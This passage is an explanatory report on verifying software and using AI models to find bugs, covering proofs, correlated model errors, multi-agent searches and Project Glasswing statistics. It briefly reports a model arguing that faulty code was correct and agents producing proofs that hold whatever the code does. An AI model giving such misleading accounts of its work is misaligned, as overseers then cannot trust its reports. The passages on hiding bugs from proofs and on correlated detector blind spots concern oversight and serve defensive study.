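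Some alternative checkers aren't fully independent. Lean's developers warn that one of them, lean4lean, derives directly from the original kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. They had fixed another kernel bug less than a week earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some proofs also depend on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that used `native_decide`, which requires trusting Lean's compiler too. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for this one included trust in the compiler. Even when a proof is sound, a compromised compiler can turn the proved source code into a harmful program.

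### The account that nobody checked

Attempting a proof can also expose a design bug before anyone writes the code. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, describes several bugs that it found or could have found this way.

Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions and execute them slightly later. When they accept a transaction, they can check only the sender's balance from three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 MON, its currency, in each account for transaction fees. With some exceptions, it cancels any transaction that would spend the reserve on something else.

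Category Labs wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. If one couldn't, execution of the block would abort and the blockchain would halt.

In the original design, Monad checked the reserve only in the account that sent the transaction. But an account's owner can authorize a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, to act for the account, and other people's transactions can then cause it to spend money. Suppose Alice has such an account with 10 MON, and Monad has accepted a transaction from her with a fee of 1 MON. Before it runs:

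1. Bob sends a transaction that calls the contract on Alice's account.
2. The contract transfers all 10 MON to someone else.
3. Monad checks Bob's reserve, finds nothing wrong and allows the transfer.
4. Alice's transaction runs, but she has no money to pay the fee.

In outline, a proof would go through the block one transaction at a time, showing that every account can still pay the fees it owes. After Bob's transaction, the check guarantees this for Bob's account, but nothing guarantees it for Alice's, so the proof can't continue. Asking how Alice's balance might have fallen leads to the counterexample.

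Category Labs found the bug in July 2025 while writing its proof by hand in Rocq, which took four person-weeks. It changed the design to check every account whose balance the transaction affects, except smart contracts.

### Review and proof on the same bugs

In June 2026, the company gave the original design to Claude Opus 4.8 for an ordinary review. The model missed the sender-only check, although it found a different real bug that the company considers perhaps more subtle. Category Labs also tried several models on three other bugs:

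| Bug | Model | Ordinary review | With a formal specification or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve checked only for the sender | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | No trial reported |
| Delayed change to the size of a reserve | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed | Found while attempting a proof |
| Delayed change to the size of a reserve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed | Found with the help of an older design's proof |
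| Delayed change to the size of a reserve | GPT-5.4 | Found | No trial reported |
| Delayed change to the size of a reserve | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found | No trial reported |
| Outdated balance in parallel execution | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | Found when asked for a counterexample |
| Hash function reads past an array | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | No trial reported |

The parallel-execution bug appeared in the code after the company had proved the design. Monad runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances, and reruns a transaction if a balance it relied on has changed too much. The reserve check didn't properly record that it relied on a balance, so Monad could accept a result based on an outdated balance. The bug crashed one computer on the test network. The proof missed the bug because the model of the design left out parallel execution. Category Labs has since proved that the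 corrected C++ function matches the model.

When the company gave Claude a formal specification of that function and asked for a detailed informal proof, Claude argued that the faulty code was correct. It found the bug only when asked for a counterexample.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the hash bug, because the function could pass every test with one compiler and fail with another. The function received a pointer to a 32-byte array and read 64 bytes in order to include the next array. The arrays are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard forbids reading the second through a pointer to the first, so a compiler may treat the code as if this never happens. In a small example with a similar mistake, GCC 15 gave no warning and produced a program that returned 123 when the value in memory was 0. The company found the bug while proving the code against a formal model of C++. Claude missed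 it even when told to look for this general kind of problem.

Category Labs was assessing its own code, and it acknowledges that its sample is too small for firm conclusions. Its choice of bugs favours formal verification, which had found three of the four. Earlier discussions of the delayed-change bug may also have been in the newer models' training data.

The benefit may not come from proof. A formal specification gives the model the rule that the code should follow, and in Anthropic's test this alone greatly improved code review. In the parallel-execution trial, the successful request was also a second attempt in the same conversation, and asking for a counterexample may have hinted that one existed.

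A fair test would need bugs that neither method had found first, such as ones planted by outsiders in code the models had never seen. The testers would give the same model one of four tasks: review the code, review it with the rule stated in plain English, look for a counterexample to the formal specification, or write a full proof. They would run each version several times with the same budget and count false positives as well as bugs. If the plain-English rule worked as well as the formal specification, the advantage would come from knowing the rule.

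### Good proofs of bad specifications

Agents have made proofs much less work to write. Category Labs estimates that agents could now do more than 95% of the work on its four-week proof and cut the time to under a week. In January 2026, OpenAI's Codex changed the model to allow adjustable reserves and proved it again almost automatically. But proofs still often take days, and agents may spend that time trying to prove something false. The company therefore asks the agent to look for counterexamples first and tries a proof only if it finds none.

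Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems. For each problem, an agent must turn an English description into a Lean specification, write the program and prove it correct. In the benchmark's original evaluation, no system completed more than one of the 161. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 completed 75.2% to 96.2% of the problems whose supplied materials were sound.

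These figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected those judgements. Under the original scoring rules, the best result was 59 out of 161. The problems are also tiny compared with a blockchain client.

Sosso and colleagues found probable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Many of the specifications were too weak, as in the sorting example. An earlier check with property-based testing had flagged only 18 entries.

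Many of the errors surfaced when an agent wrote its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. This is like testing a program against a second implementation, and it also misses mistakes that both versions share. A difference between the two specifications may also mean only that the English description is ambiguous.

If the same model writes both the program and its specification, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof will still succeed. Using several models may help. When Claude and Kimi interpreted a description differently from the reference, their specifications were usually stricter, while GPT-5.4's were usually looser.

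### Hiding a bug from a proof

If lean-zip's 105.8 million fuzzing runs had been independent random samples, finding no memory errors would imply, with 95% confidence, that they occur in fewer than about one run in 35 million. A bug as rare as the shop's secret coupon could easily fall below that limit. An attempt to prove that the shop never sells below half price would fail because of that coupon, however rarely its number came up.

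If the model and the trusted base are right, a proof has zero probability of missing a violation of the proved property, but its probability of missing any other bug can be as high as one.

An attacker can study a formal specification, as well as a test suite, and design a bug to evade it. De Moura argues that specifications protect against deliberately hidden bugs because attackers can evade tests in this way. However, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to turn off the code that stops a server from executing the same request twice, and the altered system still passed verification because the specification didn't require that protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the protection. A malicious contributor could have submitted the same change with a valid proof, and an application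 that relied on the protection could then make a payment twice.

To find such gaps, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages the code and checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the developers can strengthen the specification or decide the missing behaviour doesn't matter. The tool makes only a few kinds of change, so an attacker could still find an omission it doesn't test.

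## Repeated runs, different models and cooperating agents: two experiments of 2026

The easiest way to add a detector is to run the same language model over the same code again. A developer can also switch to another model, or let many agents search together and share what they learn. If bugs differ in difficulty, the covariance formula from the Knight–Leveson discussion predicts that repeated passes will miss more bugs than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest, but only an experiment can show how many more. Two experiments published in July and August 2026 provide some numbers for language models.

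### Ten inexpensive models and 95 known bugs

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 95 vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects. All the researchers had ties to AISLE, a company that develops commercial bug-finding systems, and AISLE's system had originally found all the bugs. Each bug has a CVE, a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Forty-five are in C programs such as the encryption library OpenSSL and the Apache web server, and the rest are in web applications, 26 in PHP and 24 in JavaScript.

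For each bug, the researchers named one to seven files for the models to examine, always including the file with the main flaw. These files had a median of 911 lines. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can recognize a bug in code it is reading, not whether it would find the right file in a whole project.

Every model ran in the same scaffold, the software that feeds a model code and handles its answers. In half of the runs, the model first wrote a short briefing on the component, covering points such as which inputs an attacker might control. The model then reported up to five suspected bugs. Three rounds of sceptical review and a final check removed the weaker reports. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the remaining reports with the known vulnerability without being told which model had written them. It counted a bug as found only if a report correctly identified the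 code, cause, attack conditions and consequences.

Five of the ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and five were small commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Each model was run on every bug four times with the briefing and four times without it, for a total of 7,600 runs. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below come from the runs with the briefing.

### What extra passes of one model found

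GPT-5.6 Luna found the most bugs, 65 of the 95, in four passes. Across models, a single pass found on average 68% of the bugs that the same model found in four. The three extra passes added roughly 12 to 20 bugs per model. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug, at least one of its four passes missed it, so a single pass that reports nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

This randomness also makes an attacker's private tests less useful. Suppose a model finds a certain concealed bug in 30% of its passes. An attacker who tests the bug once has a 70% chance of seeing no report and may conclude that it is well hidden. If the defender then makes ten independent passes, there is a 97% chance that at least one will report the bug. The attacker can respond by running more tests, but each one costs money.

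Real passes are less independent than those in this example. Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a detector's strength and a bug's difficulty together determine the chance of detection. The model fitted the data much better when that chance could also depend on the particular pairing of detector and bug. Two bugs may be equally difficult on average, yet one may be easy for Luna and the other hard, and running Luna again doesn't change that.

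In this statistical model, if p is the predicted chance of detection, the probability that two passes both miss is

P(both miss) = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/(κ + 1).

The first term is the prediction for independent passes. The second is the variance term from the earlier formula, and κ controls its size. A small κ means that detection chances vary widely between pairings, so repeated passes tend to agree. Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, put κ at about 6.8 for 50 vulnerabilities they selected because models found them on some runs and not others. If κ means the same thing in both studies, a bug with a predicted detection chance of 50% would escape four passes about 11% of the time, compared with 6% if the passes were independent.

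Other evidence suggests that consistency depends heavily on the kind of bug. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models scan small JavaScript programs five times each. Claude matched 158 findings from a static analyser made by Snyk, the researchers' employer, and 134 of those appeared in all five scans. Claude also made 161 reports that the analyser had not, and 80 of those appeared in only one scan. The scan counts alone don't show how many of these 80 were real bugs. A rule-based tool could also produce the stable findings, while many of the bugs in HoF-Bench had survived years of human review and testing.

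The auditing firm zkSecurity reports that repeated runs of one model on a cryptography library "converge on roughly the same set of findings", so further runs soon stop helping. It gives no counts, and it describes the four bugs it explains in detail as little more than typing errors. For example, a function called `IsZero` checked for the value 1. A model that can spot such a mistake will probably spot it every time, so this doesn't contradict the HoF-Bench results for harder bugs.

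### Changing the model instead of repeating it

The four leading models were Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One pass from each found a combined 68 bugs on average, compared with 65 for four passes of Luna. The average covers every way of choosing one recorded pass from each model.

The mixture's gain of three bugs over Luna understates the benefit of mixing, because the other three models were weaker. Run four times on its own, each of the four models found about 60 bugs on average, eight fewer than the mixture. But a team that already knows which model is best would gain only three bugs by mixing. The researchers also chose the four models after seeing all the results, which may slightly exaggerate the benefit.

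Mixing cheap models also saved money. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 bugs for $66, while four passes by Luna found 65 for $128. Part of that advantage came from making three times as many passes. In the other AISLE study, running the strongest model repeatedly until it reached a target reliability cost about $41, while a mixture of cheap models reached it for less than $1.

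These gains don't show that the models' misses were independent. Simecek and colleagues give no single-pass score for each model, but applying their average ratio of 68% to the four-pass results suggests scores of roughly 44, 42, 39 and 38. With independent misses, the expected number of bugs that escape all four models would be

95 × (51/95) × (53/95) × (56/95) × (57/95) ≈ 10.

The four would therefore find about 85 together, but they found 68. The same calculation for Luna alone gives a prediction of 87 for its four passes:

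| Four passes | Bugs missed if passes were independent (estimate) | Bugs actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna four times | 8 | 30 |
| Each leading model once | 10 | 27 |

The predictions are not in the study. They are approximate because a model's true ratio may differ from the average, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. If three extra passes added 20 bugs for every model, the top of the researchers' range, the mixture would still be expected to miss about 10 bugs. Smaller gains would mean better single-pass scores and even fewer expected misses. Switching models removed some of the dependence between passes, but most of it remained.

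### The bugs that every model missed

The forty passes, four from each of ten models, together found 84 of the 95 bugs. No model found the other 11, and 21 were found by all ten.

The four-pass scores are enough to test independence without estimating single-pass performance. If the ten models were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected 0.03 bugs missed by all ten, and multiplying their recalls would give an expected 0.2 bugs found by all ten. The actual counts were 11 and 21, too far above these for chance to explain. The seven AIxCC systems showed the same pattern less strongly, with nine shared misses where independence predicted about one.

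Programming language accounts for much of the clustering. Nine of the 11 shared misses were in C, while 18 of the 21 bugs that every model found were in PHP or JavaScript. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript bugs, 63% of the PHP bugs and only 31% of the C bugs. The difference remained among faults in login and permission checks alone. On average, eight of the ten models found each of these faults in JavaScript, compared with three in C.

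Language is only part of the explanation. If ten models each found 31% of the C bugs and missed the others independently, all ten would miss only about one of the 45. Within the C programs, bugs in larger files were also harder to find.

Simecek and colleagues suggest that C bugs often depend on data built up over many function calls, so the evidence may lie outside the named files. In a web application, the point where untrusted input enters is more often visible. If they are right, some of the shared misses came from the experiment's design, because every model received the same files and so lacked the same evidence. The briefing, which allowed a few searches of the wider project, slightly supports this explanation. It cut shared misses from 16 to 11, but average recall rose only from 52% to 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

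A common scaffold may therefore have made the models look more alike than ten separately designed products would. The selection of bugs has the opposite effect, because AISLE's language-model system had found all 95, so the benchmark contains no bug that such systems always miss. Their blind spots could overlap more than these results suggest.

The benchmark can't measure false positives, because nobody checked the reports that didn't match a known bug. With the briefing, each model produced about four distinct reports for every known bug it found. The models may also have seen the public CVEs in training. OpenAI made both the judge and several of the detectors, and no human checked the judge's decisions.

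### Stronger models and human maintainers

HoF-Bench did not use any of the most capable models as detectors, but *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them. Its benchmark contains 265 real code changes that introduced or failed to remove vulnerabilities in large projects such as Firefox, V8 and OpenSSL. Each agent received a change, its description and the whole repository, and had to explain the root cause of the flaw.

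The best agent found 78.1% of the 265 vulnerabilities, and the top four each found about three-quarters. All eight agents together missed 23. If their misses were independent, four agents that each found three-quarters would together miss only about one. More capable models had far better recall than the cheap ones but still missed many of the same bugs.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. The judge gave these reports no credit. A person investigating one might still find the real bug, so the benchmark may understate what an agent and a human could find together.

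Yang and colleagues also changed the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. OpenAI's security tool had 8.3 percentage points lower recall than the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security scaffold raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed. Detectors built on the same model can therefore perform quite differently depending on the scaffold, a kind of diversity that HoF-Bench couldn't measure.

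People may differ from models in the bugs they find more than models differ from each other. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had ten models search the old code. The best set-up found 20.8% of the listed bugs. The agents also reported thousands of others, and a panel of models judged 84% of a sample of those to be real.

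Agents tended to find mistakes confined to a few lines, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. Even within one type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. The other models found a mix of bug types similar to Luna's.

This seems a strong argument for including people as well as several models, but the maintainers' fixes also reflect which bugs users noticed and which ones seemed worth repairing. The models had no user reports. Human reviewers reading the same code for the same purpose might find more of the same bugs as the models.

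### Why models may make the same mistakes

Two studies of general knowledge and reasoning found that models' errors are also correlated outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

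Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose they actually agree in this sense on 91%. The basic form of the measure divides the extra agreement by the largest extra agreement possible:

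(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The score ranges from 0, when the models behave as if they were independent, to 1, when they always succeed and fail together. The researchers' full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose.

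Question difficulty explained little of this trend, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, by contrast, hard parts of the problem seemed to account for many shared failures. Models may also learn the same errors from overlapping training data, but Goel and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

The percentages from these studies don't carry over directly to bug-finding. Two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but in a search for bugs, two models that report nothing both miss the bug, whatever their reasons, and so do two that give different wrong explanations. The trend is more relevant than the percentages. If it holds for code, each new generation of models will miss fewer bugs, but running several of them together will help less than their individual scores suggest.

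### Counting votes can remove the benefit

HoF-Bench counted a bug as found if at least one pass reported it. A system whose models vote, as Shellphish's did in AIxCC, can discard many of those bugs.

Suppose ten independent models each have a 20% chance of reporting a certain bug. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%, but the chance that at least seven do is below 0.1%. Requiring seven votes also helps an attacker, who then has to hide the bug from only four of the models instead of all ten.

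*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad, 2025) measured this effect with ten older models on code from the Linux kernel. When the system required 70% of the models to agree, it recognized 179 vulnerable samples. Seven of the ten models recognized more on their own, including a small version of Llama 3 that recognized 286. But that model called almost everything vulnerable, and recognized only 17 repaired samples as safe, compared with 136 for the vote. The vote therefore missed more real bugs than that model but raised fewer false alarms.

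The way developers create diversity also affects how many vulnerabilities the models miss. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five older models to classify functions as safe or vulnerable and combined them in several ways. On a dataset where only about one function in ten was vulnerable, retraining one model on random samples of the data or learning how to combine different models usually lowered recall, the share of vulnerable functions detected. Boosting, which trains each new model mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, raised recall by an average of 34% relative to a single model, but its reports were usually less accurate.

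### Forty-five agents with a shared forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects by 45 agents that could talk to each other. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and received the same prompt. The agents posted on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each reported vulnerability was valid and new.

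For comparison, Anthropic used its usual method of assigning separate agents, which did not communicate, to different parts of the code. Both searches ran on Claude Mythos Preview. The communicating group found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 21. A group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41.

Most of the gap between 266 and 21 comes from differences in token use and search area rather than from communication. The group used 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, while the separate agents used 6.5 million. The group could also search anywhere, but the separate agents were told to concentrate on each project's core directories. About half of the group's finds were outside those directories.

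| | Communicating group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Finds per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Finds per million tokens, core directories only | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group made nearly 13 times as many finds. Using four times as many tokens and searching a wider area together account for a factor of about eight, which leaves a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable within the core directories. The last row slightly understates the group's efficiency in those directories, because it also counts the tokens the group used elsewhere. But Anthropic reports only one result for each arrangement, so a difference this small could also be luck.

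One benefit of the group's design may be that agents could choose where to search. They learned to concentrate on places where bugs seemed easy to find, built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability. Separate agents could have the same freedom without a forum, but the experiment didn't test that arrangement, so it can't show whether the agents needed to communicate to find the more productive areas.

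The two methods contributed unevenly, although Anthropic calls them largely complementary. The group found 266 vulnerabilities, including 12 of the 21 (57%) that the separate agents found. The separate agents' other nine finds increased the group's total by about 3%. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results, but the overlap could never exceed 21, so it had to be small compared with 266.

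### Estimating how many bugs remain

Two searches of the same code can also help estimate how many bugs both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later take a second catch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

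For bugs, the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searches found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. Anthropic doesn't make this calculation, but its counts give

N = 21 × 266 / 12 ≈ 466.

The two searches found 275 different vulnerabilities between them, so about 191 would remain.

Even if every assumption holds, this figure is uncertain because the overlap is small. With only 21 "marked" bugs, the group's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 76%, or a total of roughly 350 to 730 bugs. The assumptions are a bigger problem than the small overlap.

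The formula assumes that finding a bug in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, and two detectors each find 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half. Each detector finds 500 bugs, and 410 of them are the same. The formula then estimates a total of only 610, because the shared bugs are almost all easy ones. If the second detector instead finds 10% of the easy half and 90% of the hard half, the two share only 90 bugs and the estimate rises to about 2,778.

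HoF-Bench allows a rough test of this bias because it contains 95 bugs. Suppose someone knew only that four models had found about 44, 42, 39 and 38 bugs, and 68 different bugs between them. Assuming independence, that person would estimate a total of about 70 and conclude that two remained, when in fact 27 did. The single-pass scores are again estimates, but the error is too large for small changes in them to remove.

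Both of Anthropic's searches used the same model, so their blind spots probably overlap and the estimate of 466 is probably too low. The searches also covered different areas, and the separate agents' results give information only about the core directories, where the group found roughly 133 vulnerabilities. Applying the formula there gives a total of about 233. The estimate of 466 assumes that the group also found 57% of the vulnerabilities everywhere else, which the overlap does not test.

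The group's rate of discovery also conflicts with the estimate. If the agents had found 57% of a fixed supply of equally difficult bugs, that rate should have fallen by more than half, but Anthropic reports that it stayed roughly constant. The supply may have been much larger than 466 bugs, or the agents may have kept improving their tools and moving to fresh code.

Mistaken reports would push the estimate the other way. An agent, not a person, judged whether the vulnerabilities were valid. If it accepted false positives that only one search reported, that search's count would rise but the overlap would not, so the formula would give a higher estimate of undiscovered bugs. Failing to recognize that two reports described the same bug could also raise the estimate.

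Paina and colleagues fitted curves to the rate at which maintainers fixed bugs that already existed in January 2025, and projected those curves forward. They estimate that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of these bugs within ten years, about three to four times the 2,457 fixed in the first 18 months. This method doesn't compare detectors, so it doesn't need independent searches, but it assumes that repairs will keep following the fitted curve. It also leaves out bugs that nobody ever fixes, which would include any that were successfully concealed.

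### What agents gain and lose by talking

A shared forum can prevent two agents from working on the same bug, and it lets them share useful discoveries. If one agent learns that a project handles lengths carelessly, 44 others can look for the same mistake elsewhere. Assigning a different file to each agent, as Carlini and colleagues did, also prevents duplication, but it doesn't let agents use each other's discoveries.

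Identical agents need such help because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at the same time to build a game, 18 gave their code branch exactly the same name. When it asked agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of project, even though they could communicate. Running 45 copies of a model therefore does not provide 45 independent detectors, whether or not the copies share a forum.

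Communication can add further dependence between agents, which the formula for two passes doesn't cover. If an agent posts that a directory contains nothing interesting, others may skip it, and they all miss any bug the first agent overlooked. Anthropic says its searchers didn't directly rely on each other's work, so a miss by one wouldn't undermine another. But the agents shared information that could influence where they searched. They also reviewed each other's reports, so a group could reject a correct finding that only one agent understood.

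Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how that could happen. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker groups had enough information but didn't use it properly.

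A reviewer who notices an odd function in a distant file could face a similar situation if three colleagues, who may have read only the main file, agree that the code is safe. If the reviewer defers to them, the group loses the one observation that the others had not made. The tasks in this experiment were not code reviews, though, and a reviewer with a working demonstration of a bug would have a much stronger case than one who only suspected it.

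A search could keep some of both advantages by having agents work alone and record their findings before the forum opens. The separate results would give a cleaner measure of overlap, and no agent could talk another out of a discovery before it was recorded. However, the agents would duplicate some work during the first stage.

Testing whether that cost is worthwhile would require a more controlled version of Anthropic's experiment. Groups of agents with and without a forum would search the same directories with the same number of tokens, and people would check the results. Repeating each arrangement several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Adding groups that mix models from different companies would show whether 45 agents share fewer blind spots when they don't all run the same model.

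## Deciding which reports are real: Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners, including companies that build and maintain essential software, access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The partners publish little about what they find, so outsiders can follow reports from start to finish only for the open-source projects.

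In Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents, another agent decided which findings were valid. In Glasswing's open-source search, people make most of these decisions, and Anthropic says their work limits the speed of the whole process.

### From candidate to patch

A report begins as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the bug, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If it is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic normally gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, but if a patch comes sooner, it publishes them about 45 days after the patch.

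Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the totals for 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that proved to be real bugs | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Assessed candidates that kept a high or critical rating | 1,094 (62.4%) |

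Both percentages are shares of the 1,752. Applying the second one to all 6,202 gives Anthropic's estimate of nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This assumes that the other 4,450 candidates were as likely to be serious vulnerabilities as the ones people had assessed. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the estimate is too high.

Some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for the outside review. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) cites a total of 1,596 reports to 281 projects by 22 May. According to Anthropic, 1,129 of these had skipped the review and the other 467 had gone through it.

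In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use them to exploit unpatched bugs. As a partial answer, it keeps a public ledger with a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check it against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the report since posting the hash, but not that the bug is real.

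### What the November totals count

Anthropic (2026) updated its totals on 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the same ledger and is the source of 217, the figure favoured by people who follow patching companies.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | Candidates from all the Claude models in the search, before review |
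| 7,349 | Entries in the ledger, including duplicates and withdrawn findings |
| 6,376 | Candidates that the outside firms had reviewed |
| 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real (94.2%) |
| 5,087 | Reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| 629 | Reported bugs for which maintainers had released a patch |
| 217 | Ledger entries with the status "fixed" |

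VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, argues that repairs have stalled, because the ledger gained only 15 "fixed" entries in two months. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 "fixed" entries are only part of the 629 patched bugs. It's unclear why the ledger gives the other 412 a different status. The patched total had risen by 208 since September, when VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) recorded 421 on Anthropic's dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

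VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. Maintainers can't patch bugs that nobody has reported to them, so a fairer comparison is 629 out of 5,087 reports, or 12%. That is still low, but more than half of those reports entered the ledger after early September.

The ledger's duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650 over the same period. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a report of the same bug as another of its own findings, so 37,966 overstates the number of distinct bugs. VulnCheck took this rise as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first, but the increase doesn't measure how often outsiders found them.

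The 94.2% figure covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In a smaller test, excluding duplicates lowered the share of findings counted as valid from 99% to 88%. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that sends reports to maintainers without human review. One finding was invalid, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure.

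Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The partners reported their own results in a survey, so this total isn't comparable with the open-source figures.

### Five questions about one report

A reviewer who calls a report "real" may be answering any of several questions. Running code can settle some of them.

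| Question | What running code can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fault occur? | Whether a test triggers it in the version that users run | Faults that no test has triggered |
| Can an attacker reach it? | Whether a particular outside input gets there | Whether some other input could, and how people deploy the program |
| Is the behaviour intended? | What the program does | What its maintainers want it to do |
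| Is the bug already known? | Whether the test still fails on the latest version | Whether two reports describe the same mistake |
| How serious is it? | What one attack achieves | How much that matters to the program's users |

In *The triage is the product*, Nikos Baxevanis (2026) describes how his team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs many agents to look for bugs in the network's software. The agents found real bugs, including one that let an attacker remotely crash a component of Ethereum's communication system. But most candidates were wrong, duplicated others or fell outside the project's scope. The team accepts a finding only if it comes with a test that reproduces the fault when someone other than the test's author runs it.

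Even a working test can be misleading. Agents repeatedly reported crashes that happened only in a debug build, a version of the program with extra checks for developers. For example, adding 1 to an 8-bit number already at its limit of 255 might stop a debug build, but in the version users run, the number would wrap around to 0. The reported crash is then a false alarm. The wrong value could still do damage later, as it did in the V8 bug whose assertion was missing from the release build, but showing that requires a separate test.

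Other tests started from an internal value that no outside input could produce. In the shop program, a test that calls `final_price` directly with a tier of 3 has this flaw if every caller rejects that tier. If a test triggered the bug by submitting an order through the shop's website, it would show that outside input can reach the bug. If the order didn't trigger it, outside input might still reach the bug by another route.

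Agents also produced formal proofs of statements that were true regardless of what the code did. The proof that `badSort` returns a sorted list has a similar weakness.

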